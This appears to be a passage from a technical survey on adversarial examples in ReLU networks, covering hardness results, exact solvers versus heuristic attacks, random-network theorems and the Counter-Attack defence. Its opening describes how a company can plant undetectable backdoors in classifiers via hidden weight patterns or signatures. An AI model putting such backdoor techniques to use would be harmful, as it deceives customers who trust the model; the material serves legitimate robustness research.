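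A customer who inspects this network might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction for networks with one hidden layer of cosines and random weights. The company draws the weights from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a hidden periodic pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and changes the class. Distinguishing these weights from Gaussian ones is at least as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems. However, anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the average-case hardness of finding a large group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph.

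Wurm studied the worst-case version of backdoor detection and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger from a finite set of values is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. As he notes, this result and that of Goldwasser and colleagues do not imply each other. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can have many easy instances, and a backdoor that nobody can detect in one family of networks does not determine how hard detection is in the worst case.

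In these constructions, the hardness disadvantages the customer. Even if the customer specifies a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers, the company can return a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. With the cosine construction, no efficient test can distinguish such a classifier from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. Garg and colleagues had instead used signatures to protect the classifier.

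Planting hard-to-find adversarial examples also leaves the ordinary ones in place. If PGD finds an adversarial example x′ for an input x on the original classifier, x′ almost certainly works on the signature-based version too, because no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two behave differently. In the constructions that hide patterns in the weights, PGD must succeed about as often as on honestly trained networks, because otherwise running it would reveal the backdoor. An altered classifier can therefore resist all efficient attackers who lack the key only if the original already resisted them.

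## How close practical attacks come to the exact minimum

On small trained networks, heuristic attacks usually find an adversarial example only a few per cent farther away than the nearest one. The worst-case theorems don't predict this, since approximating the distance to the decision boundary within any constant factor is NP-hard. Researchers measure the gap by running a heuristic attack and an exact solver on the same inputs. The distance found by the attack divided by the exact minimum is the attack's approximation factor α on that input, but it doesn't bound the factor on other inputs.

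### Early comparisons

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a network that classified MNIST images, which are small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden ReLUs. They attacked each of ten images towards each of the nine wrong digits, for 90 attacks in total.

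Their heuristic was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradient steps to minimise the distance plus a penalty that disappears once the input reaches the target class. Starting from the attack's result, the exact solver Reluplex found the minimum to within 0.001. They also tried the L1 distance, and a second network that used adversarial training, learning from examples that PGD generated during training.

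| Network and distance | Runs that Reluplex finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six finished runs are too few to support a conclusion about the standard network under L1. In the other three rows, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many individual cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% below, depending on the target digit. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. A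 small step towards the nearest example was enough to correct this, but random steps hardly helped, so restarting from random points would not have fixed these cases.

The finished runs were not a representative sample. The heuristic's average L∞ distance over all 90 attacks on the standard network was 0.063, so the 52 unfinished runs must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the average for the finished ones.

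Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) presented a much faster exact solver, MIPVerify, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They used it to measure adversarial error at a fixed radius ε, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unperturbed or after some perturbation within ε. For five MNIST networks, the solver determined whether each of the 10,000 test images counted towards this error.

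| Training method and L∞ radius | Error without attack | Adversarial error, PGD | Adversarial error, exact | Share of attackable images that PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, ε = 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| Certified, ε = 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Certified, ε = 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Certified, ε = 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

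The last column can be calculated from the other three and excludes images the network gets wrong without an attack. PGD missed few adversarial examples at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 it missed them for 976 images.

PGD mostly failed on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to where PGD starts, since it succeeds if the gradient leads from there to an adversarial example. When the minimum distance is close to ε, adversarial examples take up little of the ball, so probably few starting points lead to them. At the same minimum distance, PGD also did worse on networks trained to resist larger perturbations.

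### The UG100 measurements

Marro and Lombardi compared distances on a much larger scale and published the results as a dataset called UG100. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset they took three architectures with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and trained each in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an additional loss that favours stable ReLUs. That gave nine networks per dataset. The experiment, which used the L∞ distance, ran as follows:

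1. Take 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10.
2. Run seven heuristics on each image and network, and keep the nearest adversarial example that any of them finds.
3. Give this distance to MIPVerify as an upper bound, and let it search for a nearer example for up to two hours.
4. Keep the case only if MIPVerify proves that its final answer is the minimum.

The seven heuristics were PGD, the closely related Basic Iterative Method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool, the Brendel–Bethge attack, a one-step gradient method and random noise. Starting the solver from their result does not bias the comparison, because a proof that no nearer example exists is valid wherever the search starts.

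With the strongest settings, the heuristics' average distance was 4.09% above the exact average on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the gaps were 4.65% and 2.04%. With the strongest settings, 80% of the MNIST distances and 98% of the CIFAR-10 distances were within 1/255 of the minimum. That margin is the smallest possible change to a pixel in an 8-bit image.

| Training | MNIST, mean of three networks (range) | CIFAR-10, mean of three networks (range) |
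|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% (1.5 to 4.5) | 1.7% (1.4 to 2.1) |
| Adversarial | 5.2% (2.5 to 8.8) | 3.6% (3.1 to 4.4) |
| Adversarial, with stable ReLUs | 3.9% (2.1 to 4.8) | 1.3% (0.3 to 2.4) |

The heuristic distances also predicted the exact ones well. A straight line fitted to the two sets of distances had an average R² between 0.990 and 0.998, depending on the dataset and settings. R² is the share of the variation in one set that the line accounts for, so a value near 1 means a simple correction would remove most of the error. The corrected distance is useful to a defender who wants an estimate, but not to an attacker, who needs an actual example.

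These results depend on combining attacks. With the strong settings, PGD alone overestimated the minimum by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10, and DeepFool alone by 22% and 6%. More computation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the Brendel–Bethge attack was off by 509% with the strong settings and by 51% with the faster ones. An attacker can tolerate such failures by running several attacks and keeping the best result, which is easy to do.

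The whole process, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or roughly 1.1 core-hours for each image and network. The faster heuristics took about 8 hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card, or 0.7 seconds for each image and network. The hardware differs too much for an exact ratio, but the heuristics clearly needed far less computation. Even so, needing about an hour on one processor core would hardly stop an attacker who wanted the exact minimum for a network of this size.

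### Which cases and networks UG100 leaves out

MIPVerify failed to prove a minimum in 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and Marro and Lombardi excluded these from the comparison. Cases that are hard for an exact solver may also be hard for heuristics, in which case the published averages are too low.

The excluded MNIST cases could bring the overall average overshoot up to 10% only if the heuristics overshot by about 54% on them. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 50%. This rough calculation assumes that the excluded cases lay at similar distances to the rest, which may be wrong, because the unfinished runs of Carlini and colleagues lay at greater distances. A modest average could also hide some very poor results.

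The share of cases that MIPVerify finished also varied between networks. On two CIFAR-10 networks it finished only 56% and 59%, so the small overestimates for those networks describe little more than half of the images. On the three smallest CIFAR-10 networks it finished every case, so selection cannot explain why the heuristics overestimated the minimum by only 2.1% to 3.1% there. Large overestimates did not go together with many exclusions either. The largest, 8.8%, came from an MNIST network on which the solver finished 97% of cases.

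The choice of networks is a more serious limitation. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that combined reasonable accuracy with a good chance that MIPVerify would finish. Their networks are therefore unusually easy to solve exactly, and may be unusually easy for heuristics too. They also classify only between 32% and 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacks benefited from about three months of manual tuning.

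Six of the nine networks for each dataset were adversarially trained, against perturbations of 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The results therefore cover the most common way of making a network more robust, but only at small radii, and they exclude networks designed to hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built 26 networks of that kind to catch verifiers that wrongly report robustness. They picked a random point in the ball around an image and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, because a large margin made the point easier for attacks to find. At the same time, they trained the network adversarially so that it correctly classified the other points that PGD reached. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted example it found.

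This left 206 hidden examples, which exposed errors in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. Because of the filtering, the number is a poor measure of how often the method works, and the data were synthetic. But the experiment shows that training can produce networks on which good heuristics miss an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested doing this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius under test.

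A defender would gain little from planting adversarial examples as Zhou and colleagues did. Their networks resist attack because adversarial training has removed most of the other adversarial examples, and the planted ones only make the networks less safe.

### Attacked and certified accuracy on larger networks

On larger networks exact solvers often run out of time, so researchers usually report two accuracies that lie on either side of the true one. Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a heuristic attack fails to break. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. A proof rules out every adversarial example, whereas a failed attack rules out none, so

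certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the perturbation ball and a certificate gives an upper bound.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, an attack breaks 40 of them and a verifier certifies 35, leaving 25 undecided. The true robust accuracy on these images is between 35%, if all 25 have adversarial examples that the attack missed, and 60%, if all 25 are robust but the verifier couldn't certify them. We can't tell from the size of this gap which of the two tools fell short.

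Comparing verifiers on the same networks helps show how much of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD comes from the verifier. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) used L2 perturbations and 200 test images per network. The older method α-CROWN certified far fewer images than survived PGD, while the new method came close to the PGD figure on nearly all the networks. The networks and the attack were the same, so most of the original gap came from the weaker verifier. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports more than three times the certified accuracy of two established branch-and-bound verifiers on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Someone who had seen only the established verifiers' results could easily have concluded that PGD was missing many adversarial examples.

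*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a test on ten images, certified distances for normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances PGD found.

For the five networks in the table of adversarial errors above, the exact error was always closer to the error PGD found than to the best earlier certified upper bound. Those bounds were 5.82%, 15.41%, 17.50%, 35.03% and 62.49%, in the same order as the table, and the exact error lay between 11% and 42% of the way from PGD's figure to the bound. However, these networks are small, and the 42% case was at ε = 0.4.

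PGD can also rank networks wrongly. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, rather than ReLU networks. Training against larger perturbations raised these networks' exact accuracy at a small test radius but lowered the accuracy PGD measured at that radius.

The largest networks in these comparisons appear in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which tested α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The verifier runs PGD first and starts branch and bound only if PGD finds nothing. On all four benchmarks, PGD found every adversarial example that the verifier reported, and branch and bound produced only proofs of robustness. Adversarial examples may still exist in the cases the verifier left undecided.

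### How much inaccuracy an attacker can afford

Premise 4 of the argument from hardness to security states that the attacker cannot manage with a worse perturbation than the best one. In practice an attacker has a budget ε, the largest change that is likely to go unnoticed, and any adversarial example within it will do. Let d be the decision boundary distance. An attack with approximation factor α finds an example at distance α · d, so it succeeds if

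α ≤ ε / d.

The attacker's slack is ε/d, the perturbation budget divided by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the budget is 8/255 and the nearest adversarial example is 0.5/255 away, the slack is 16, so an attack still succeeds if the example it finds is 16 times as far away as the nearest one.

The UG100 averages for CIFAR-10 show that this takes little accuracy. The following table uses a budget of 8/255 and assumes that each attack's average factor with the strong settings applies to every image.

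| Attack | Average factor α | Succeeds if the minimum distance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all seven | 1.02 | 7.8/255 |
| DeepFool | 1.06 | 7.5/255 |
| PGD | 1.19 | 6.7/255 |
| One gradient step | 1.32 | 6.1/255 |
| Random noise | 13.1 | 0.6/255 |

At a minimum distance of 0.5/255, random noise, which uses no gradient, would succeed on an average image. The choice among the other attacks matters only when the minimum is close to the budget. Their factors were measured on very small networks and would differ on others, but an attack could be several times worse than these and still succeed against a network with a slack of 16.

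A defender can reduce the slack by moving the decision boundary farther away. Carlini and colleagues compared their two networks on the 35 attacks for which Reluplex finished on both. Adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although the nearest adversarial example moved closer in 7 of the 35 cases. With a budget of 0.3, the slack (the budget divided by the average minimum) falls from 7.7 to 1.8. The heuristic's average distance on the adversarially trained network was 0.18, well within that budget. An attacker would need a better search only if the budget fell between the average minimum and the heuristic's average, as a budget of 0.17 would.

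Computational hardness can therefore protect only the inputs whose minimum distance lies between ε/α and ε. Above ε there is no adversarial example to find, and below ε/α the heuristic succeeds. The network that Tjeng and colleagues trained for ε = 0.4 has an unusually large number of inputs on which the heuristic fails. Its 10,000 test images divide as follows:

- 5,102 have no adversarial example within the radius;
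- 2,613 are misclassified without any attack;
- 1,309 have an adversarial example that PGD found;
- 976 have one that PGD missed.

The difficulty of the search could protect only the images in the last group. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image in that group, and it averaged about five seconds per image over the whole test set.

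## Why gradient attacks work on random and trained networks

On almost every large ReLU network with random weights, a single gradient step that changes the input by only a few per cent finds an adversarial example. Random networks are thus easy to attack on average, even though specially built ones are hard. This result does not cover trained networks, but researchers have proved that, for some two-layer networks, ordinary training also leaves adversarial examples close to the training data.

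### One step on a random network

Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLUs and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x).

The d entries of each weight vector wᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each output sign aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network classifies x by the sign of f(x). The input x has length √d, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues analysed this network in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). Their weights are smaller by a factor of √d, which shrinks the output and the gradient equally.

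Each wᵢ · x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance d. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average square of its output is d/2. When we square the sum, the random signs make the cross terms cancel on average. The average of f(x)² is therefore (1/k) · k · d/2 = d/2, so f(x) is typically about √(d/2) in size.

The gradient is (1/√k) times the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active ReLUs. About half of the ReLUs are active, and each wᵢ has a squared length of about d. The cross terms cancel again, so the squared length of the gradient is about (1/k) · (k/2) · d = d/2.

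The output and the gradient thus have the same typical size, √(d/2). If the gradient stays constant, a step of length t along it, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, changes the output by t · √(d/2), so a step of length about 1 is enough to change the output's sign. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so the input has length 55 and a step of length 1 changes the input by about 2%.

The required step length is exactly |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. In a wide network f(x) is approximately Gaussian, so the step is shorter than 1 for about 68% of random networks, shorter than 2 for 95% and shorter than 3 for 99.7%. A step of length 3 is 5.4% of the input's length.

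The same estimate works for the L∞ distance. The entries of the gradient average about 0.56 in absolute value, so moving every coordinate by t in the direction that pushes the output toward zero changes the output by about 0.56 · t · d. With d = 3,072, the typical output is 39, so t has to be about 0.023 to cancel it.

An attack can use a much shorter step if it follows the gradient than if it moves in a random direction. A random step of length 1 changes the output by only about 0.7, so a random step would have to be roughly as long as the input to succeed. This fits the measurements in UG100, where random noise did far worse than one gradient step.

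### Why the gradient hardly changes

The gradient changes only when a ReLU switches between active and inactive. For a step δ of length 1, wᵢ · δ is typically about 1, while wᵢ · x is typically about 55, so only ReLUs whose input wᵢ · x is already close to 0 can switch.

For a fixed step δ at right angles to x, the probability that a given ReLU switches is the angle between x and x + δ divided by 180°. With d = 3,072 the angle is 1.03°, so the probability is 0.57%, and about 57 ReLUs switch in a layer of 10,000. Each switch adds or removes one term of the gradient. By the same cancellation as before, the change in the gradient has a squared length of about 0.0057 · d, compared with d/2 for the gradient, so the change is about 11% as long as the gradient. This ratio is proportional to d^(−1/4), and for an input with 150,528 coordinates it is 4%.

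This calculation is not yet a proof, because the gradient step depends on the weights and is not fixed in advance. Bubeck and colleagues therefore showed that the gradient changes little for every step in a ball at once. They covered the ball with a fine grid, bounded the change at every grid point, and showed that at most 4d ReLUs can switch between a grid point and its immediate surroundings. The layer has to be wide enough that 4d ReLUs are a small share of it, which is one reason their theorem requires k to be larger than d.

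A nearly constant gradient also means that no other attack can do much better than a gradient step. Suppose that within the ball the gradient changes by at most a fraction r of its length g. The output cannot reach zero at any distance below |f(x)|/((1 + r)g), and the gradient step reaches zero by distance |f(x)|/((1 − r)g). The step's approximation factor is therefore at most (1 + r)/(1 − r), or 1.22 for r = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. One step comes close to finding the minimum distance on these networks, even though approximating that distance within any constant factor is NP-hard in the worst case.

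The hard networks from the 3SAT reduction are different because the attacker has to move the input much farther. In Wurm's clause-counting network with n variables, the step from the centre of the cube to a corner has length √n/2, the same as the length of the centre vector itself. That step switches a ReLU for every variable, so the gradient near the centre predicts the output at the corner poorly.

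### What the theorems assume

Four papers extended the estimate to more and more random networks.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Attack | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Constant number of layers, each much narrower than the one before | Many tiny gradient steps | ‖x‖/√d, times logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, wider than about d · log² d but narrower than about e^(d^0.24) | One gradient step | ‖x‖/√d, times a constant |
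| Bartlett and colleagues | Constant number of layers, none too narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step | ‖x‖/√d, times a constant that grows exponentially with depth |
| Montanari and Wu | Constant number of layers, with no upper limit on width | One gradient step | ‖x‖/√d, times a factor that may grow as slowly as we like |

All four theorems concern L2 distance and large d. In each, the input is fixed before the weights are drawn. The weights are Gaussian, except for the output weights in Bubeck and colleagues, which are random signs. For any fixed input, the attack succeeds on nearly all networks, so on a typical random network it succeeds for most inputs, whatever distribution they come from. A defence based on average-case hardness would need attacks to fail on most inputs.

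*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first of these results. Its proof requires the gradient to stay above a minimum length, but not to be constant. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns of inactive ReLUs set to zero. Since each layer is much narrower than the one before, its matrix can still produce every output direction after losing most of its columns. With weights scaled so that the output is about 1 in size, the gradient's length therefore stays above a positive constant throughout a ball of radius about √(log d). The output at x is almost always smaller than √(log d), so following the gradient must eventually take the output through zero. The attack takes many small steps because the gradient's direction may change on the way.

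Bubeck and colleagues showed that one gradient step is enough when the hidden layer is wider than the input. Let d be the input dimension, k the width of the hidden layer, and γ the acceptable failure probability. If k ≥ C₁ · d · log² d and d/log d ≥ C₂ · log⁴ k · log(1/γ), a step of length at most C₃ · √(log(1/γ)) changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 1 − γ, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

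They also tested random networks directly, using 100 inputs on each of 100 networks. With one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the sign of the output in all 10,000 cases once d and k were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but needed larger d and k. A step along the sum of all the vectors aᵢwᵢ, a direction that does not depend on the input, also works. By the estimate above, this step has to be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step.

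For networks with several layers, *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) again proves that the network is nearly linear around the input, provided the narrowest layer is at least as wide as a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. This condition is mild in the limit of large networks, but the power in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so no network of practical size meets it. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

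Bartlett and colleagues also showed that some limit on depth is necessary. Every random ReLU layer brings the directions of different inputs closer together. In a wide network, the angle between two opposite inputs is 90° after one layer, about 71° after two and about 60° after three. With at least d³ sufficiently wide layers, the output is almost the same for all inputs of a given length, so with high probability the network puts them all in one class. Such a network has no adversarial examples among these inputs, but it is useless as a classifier.

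Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by showing only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input x. The gradient at x depends on the first layer's weights, but which ReLUs are active at x depends only on the part of each weight vector that points along x. The remaining part is still random and independent, so the output after a step along the gradient is almost as easy to analyse as if the direction were independent of the weights. The theorem also covers many activation functions besides ReLU.

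Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth and any width have adversarial examples near a given input. The proof uses the fact that rotating the input does not change the distribution of outputs over random networks. If both classes contain a substantial share of the rotated inputs, almost every rotated input is close to one in the other class. The proof does not give a way to find the adversarial examples.

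*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives an attack that takes one gradient step of constant length. The step changes the class with probability at least 95% if the depth is constant and the width does not grow too much from layer to layer. The proof needs a smooth activation function, and Daniely and Mehalel only conjecture that the result holds for ReLU. Both papers also require the number of channels (values per position) to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph has three channels at any resolution.

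### What gradient training converges to

Training changes the weights to fit data, so a property of random networks may not hold after training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied trained networks. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs with biases and are trained on examples xᵢ of length √d with labels yᵢ = ±1.

A network can keep lowering its training loss after it has classified every example correctly, simply by scaling up its weights. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where this leads for two standard losses, the exponential and the logistic. If the steps are infinitely small and training continues for ever, the weights approach, up to scaling, a stationary point of this problem:

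minimise the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

Training therefore favours networks that fit the data with small weights and biases. Vardi and colleagues illustrate why this can reduce robustness. They consider d examples at right angles to one another, half positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one ReLU per example, both output exactly 1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one.

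| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the ReLU for example xⱼ | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of each ReLU | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squares of all parameters | 2d + 4 | d + 1 |
| L2 change that flips a positive example | √d/2 | just over √2 |
| The same for d = 3,072 | 27.7 | 1.4 |

In the network with biases, each ReLU stays inactive until the input is fairly close to its own example, so a small change to the input can affect only one ReLU. Without biases, each example lies on the switching boundary of all the other ReLUs. Moving a positive example slightly towards all the negative examples at once activates half of the network, and the many small negative contributions add up. But training favours the network without biases, because its sum of squared parameters is only about half that of the robust network.

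The general theorem covers every stationary point. Let m be the number of examples and p the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two of them. If m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and each class has at least a fixed share of the examples, a single vector

z = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ

flips all of them, where η is a positive number. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). For a number of nearly orthogonal examples proportional to d, that is a constant. For about √d/log d random examples, it is about d^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. In both cases there is also a network that classifies the data correctly and can be fooled only by changes of length proportional to √d.

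An attacker can find the direction of z by adding up the positive training examples and subtracting the negative ones. This requires the training data, but not the weights or a gradient. The same direction works on every network that training might converge to, whatever its width.

The limit on m is restrictive because practical datasets often have more examples than input dimensions. Vardi and colleagues relaxed it to apply only to examples on the margin, those whose output is exactly 1 or −1. They also ran experiments on random data beyond what the theorem covers, with up to d^1.5 examples in up to 1,000 dimensions. Perturbations along a single direction, far smaller than √d, still flipped the classification of every example close to the margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set in each experiment. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

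This result concerns the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studied how such networks treat new inputs when the data fall into clusters. According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), it showed that gradient training reaches networks that classify new inputs perfectly but are vulnerable to small L2 changes, even though robust networks exist. *Feature Averaging* analyses gradient descent during training on similar data, not only its end point.

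Training does not always produce fragile networks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for mixtures of Gaussians with orthonormal centres. Robustness therefore depends on the data and the details of the network, and the results of Vardi and colleagues do not hold for gradient training in general.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with images scaled to Euclidean norm 28. Gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of 1,000 images at a distance of a few units, compared with an estimate of about 1 for random networks.

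### Attacks that need no gradient

Some polynomial-time attacks work on every classifier if the data distribution is simple enough. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many independent coordinates, almost every point is close to any set that isn't too small.

For example, the chance of more than 5,100 heads in 10,000 fair coin tosses is only about 2%. Yet a typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so changing about 100 tails to heads, or 1% of the tosses, is enough to pass 5,100. A similar bound on the number of changes holds for any set of sequences with the same probability, however complicated its shape.

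Suppose an input has 3,072 independent coordinates and a classifier assigns a random input to the attacker's target class with probability 10%. A standard concentration inequality then implies that at least 90% of all inputs can reach the target class by changing at most 119 coordinates, or about 4%. This holds for every classifier, including an adversarially trained one.

The attacker cannot learn from concentration alone which coordinates to change. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody solved this for inputs with independent coordinates in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018). Roughly, the attacker goes through the coordinates in order, draws random completions of the input at each one to estimate how likely the input is to end up in the target region, and changes the coordinate if that raises the probability enough. The attacker needs only to query the classifier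 and sample from the data distribution. The number of changes is close to what the existence theorem gives.

Their method left open the case where the target region has small probability, such as 1/n for n coordinates. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) addresses this case and gives optimal bounds for the same distance.

These attacks are consistent with both NP-hardness and the signature-based classifier of Garg and colleagues. In a clause-counting network whose formula has a single solution, class 1 occupies an exponentially small part of the cube, so random completions would almost never fall in it and the attacker's estimates would be useless. In the signature-based classifier, the input coordinates are not independent, because a valid signature depends on the message it signs.

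Both the assumption and the distance fit images poorly. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, and the distance is the number of coordinates that change, regardless of how much each one changes. An attacker might therefore have to turn 119 values from black to white. People would usually notice that, but they might miss a small change to every pixel.

### Networks outside these theorems

Adversarial training is designed to remove the weakness that the random-network theorems rely on. It penalises a network whenever a short step changes the class, so the ratio of output to gradient need not stay as small as in a random network. According to Bubeck and colleagues, training against one-step attacks can make networks fairly robust to those attacks, but Mądry and colleagues found that attacks with several steps still succeed. Training against multi-step attacks works better, though there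 is still no full theoretical account of why.

The results on gradient training analyse only the ordinary loss and networks with one hidden layer, so they do not fill this gap. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether networks that start from random weights remain nearly linear after training. The random-network theorems also assume plain stacks of fully connected or convolutional layers, without the attention layers and skip connections found in many large modern models.

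The evidence that heuristic attacks work on adversarially trained networks and large modern architectures is therefore empirical. Exact solvers have confirmed this only on small networks. A defence can also make an attack fail by making gradients useless, without removing the adversarial examples.

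## Counter-Attack and the relative cost of attacking, training and checking

Making a ReLU network robust can be harder than attacking it, because the training problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above the NP-complete attack problem. Marro and Lombardi, who proved this, designed Counter-Attack to make attacking harder than defending. The defender solves an NP-hard problem for each query, while an attacker trying to evade the defence must solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete one.

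| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier | What is f(x)? | polynomial time |
| Attack it at x | Is there an x′ near x in another class? | NP-complete |
| Certify x | Do all x′ near x have the class of x? | coNP-complete |
| Train for robustness at x | Are there parameters for which all x′ near x have the class of x? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Evade Counter-Attack from x | Is there an x′ in another class such that all x″ near x′ share its class? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

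### How robust training encodes a formula

The proof for training starts from a 3SAT formula whose variables are split into two groups, a and b. The problem is to decide whether some assignment to the a variables makes the formula false for every assignment to the b variables. A 1976 theorem by Larry Stockmeyer implies that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Marro and Lombardi turn it into a training problem.

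1. Give the network one input for each b variable, and read values above ½ as true.
2. Give it one adjustable parameter for each a variable, which may be 0 or 1. All other weights are fixed.
3. Let the network return class 1 if the formula is true and class 0 if it is false, except that the centre (½, ..., ½) is always in class 0.
4. Ask for parameters that make the network locally robust at the centre, with L∞ radius ½.

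For any given parameters, an adversarial example is an assignment to the b variables that makes the formula true, so the network is robust exactly when no such assignment exists. Two formulas with one variable in each group show the two possible outcomes.

| Formula | a = 0 | a = 1 | Robust setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a or b) and (a or not b) | false for both values of b | true for both values of b | a = 0 |
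| (a or b) and (not a or not b) | true for b = 1 | true for b = 0 | none |

### Why the parameters have to be restricted

A network whose output weights are all 0 returns the same class for every input, so it is robust at every radius. If training can set every weight freely, the answer to the training question is therefore always yes. The hardness depends on restricting which settings are valid. Marro and Lombardi include a polynomial-time test of validity, v, in every instance, and in their proof v accepts only settings made of 0s and 1s.

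Real training also has to produce an accurate network, which excludes constant classifiers. The test v could include this requirement, because measuring accuracy on a training set takes polynomial time, but the proof doesn't use it. The robust settings in the proof are exactly those that make the classifier constant, because the ball around the centre contains every assignment to the b variables. The theorem therefore shows that finding robust parameters can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard when most of the network is frozen, but not that finding parameters that are both accurate and robust is equally hard when the defender can adjust every weight.

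The printed theorem states the condition incorrectly. It requires parameters θ such that, *if* θ is valid, the network is robust. Any invalid θ satisfies this automatically, so in the proof's own networks setting a parameter to ½ would always give the answer yes. The condition should be that θ is valid *and* the network is robust. The conference version by Marro and Lombardi has the same formula, but the hardness proof in the appendix uses the correct "and". The appendix's proof that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ has the opposite error. It requires every x′ to lie in the ball, instead of requiring the right class only for those x′ that do. Both errors are easy to correct, and the theorem still holds.

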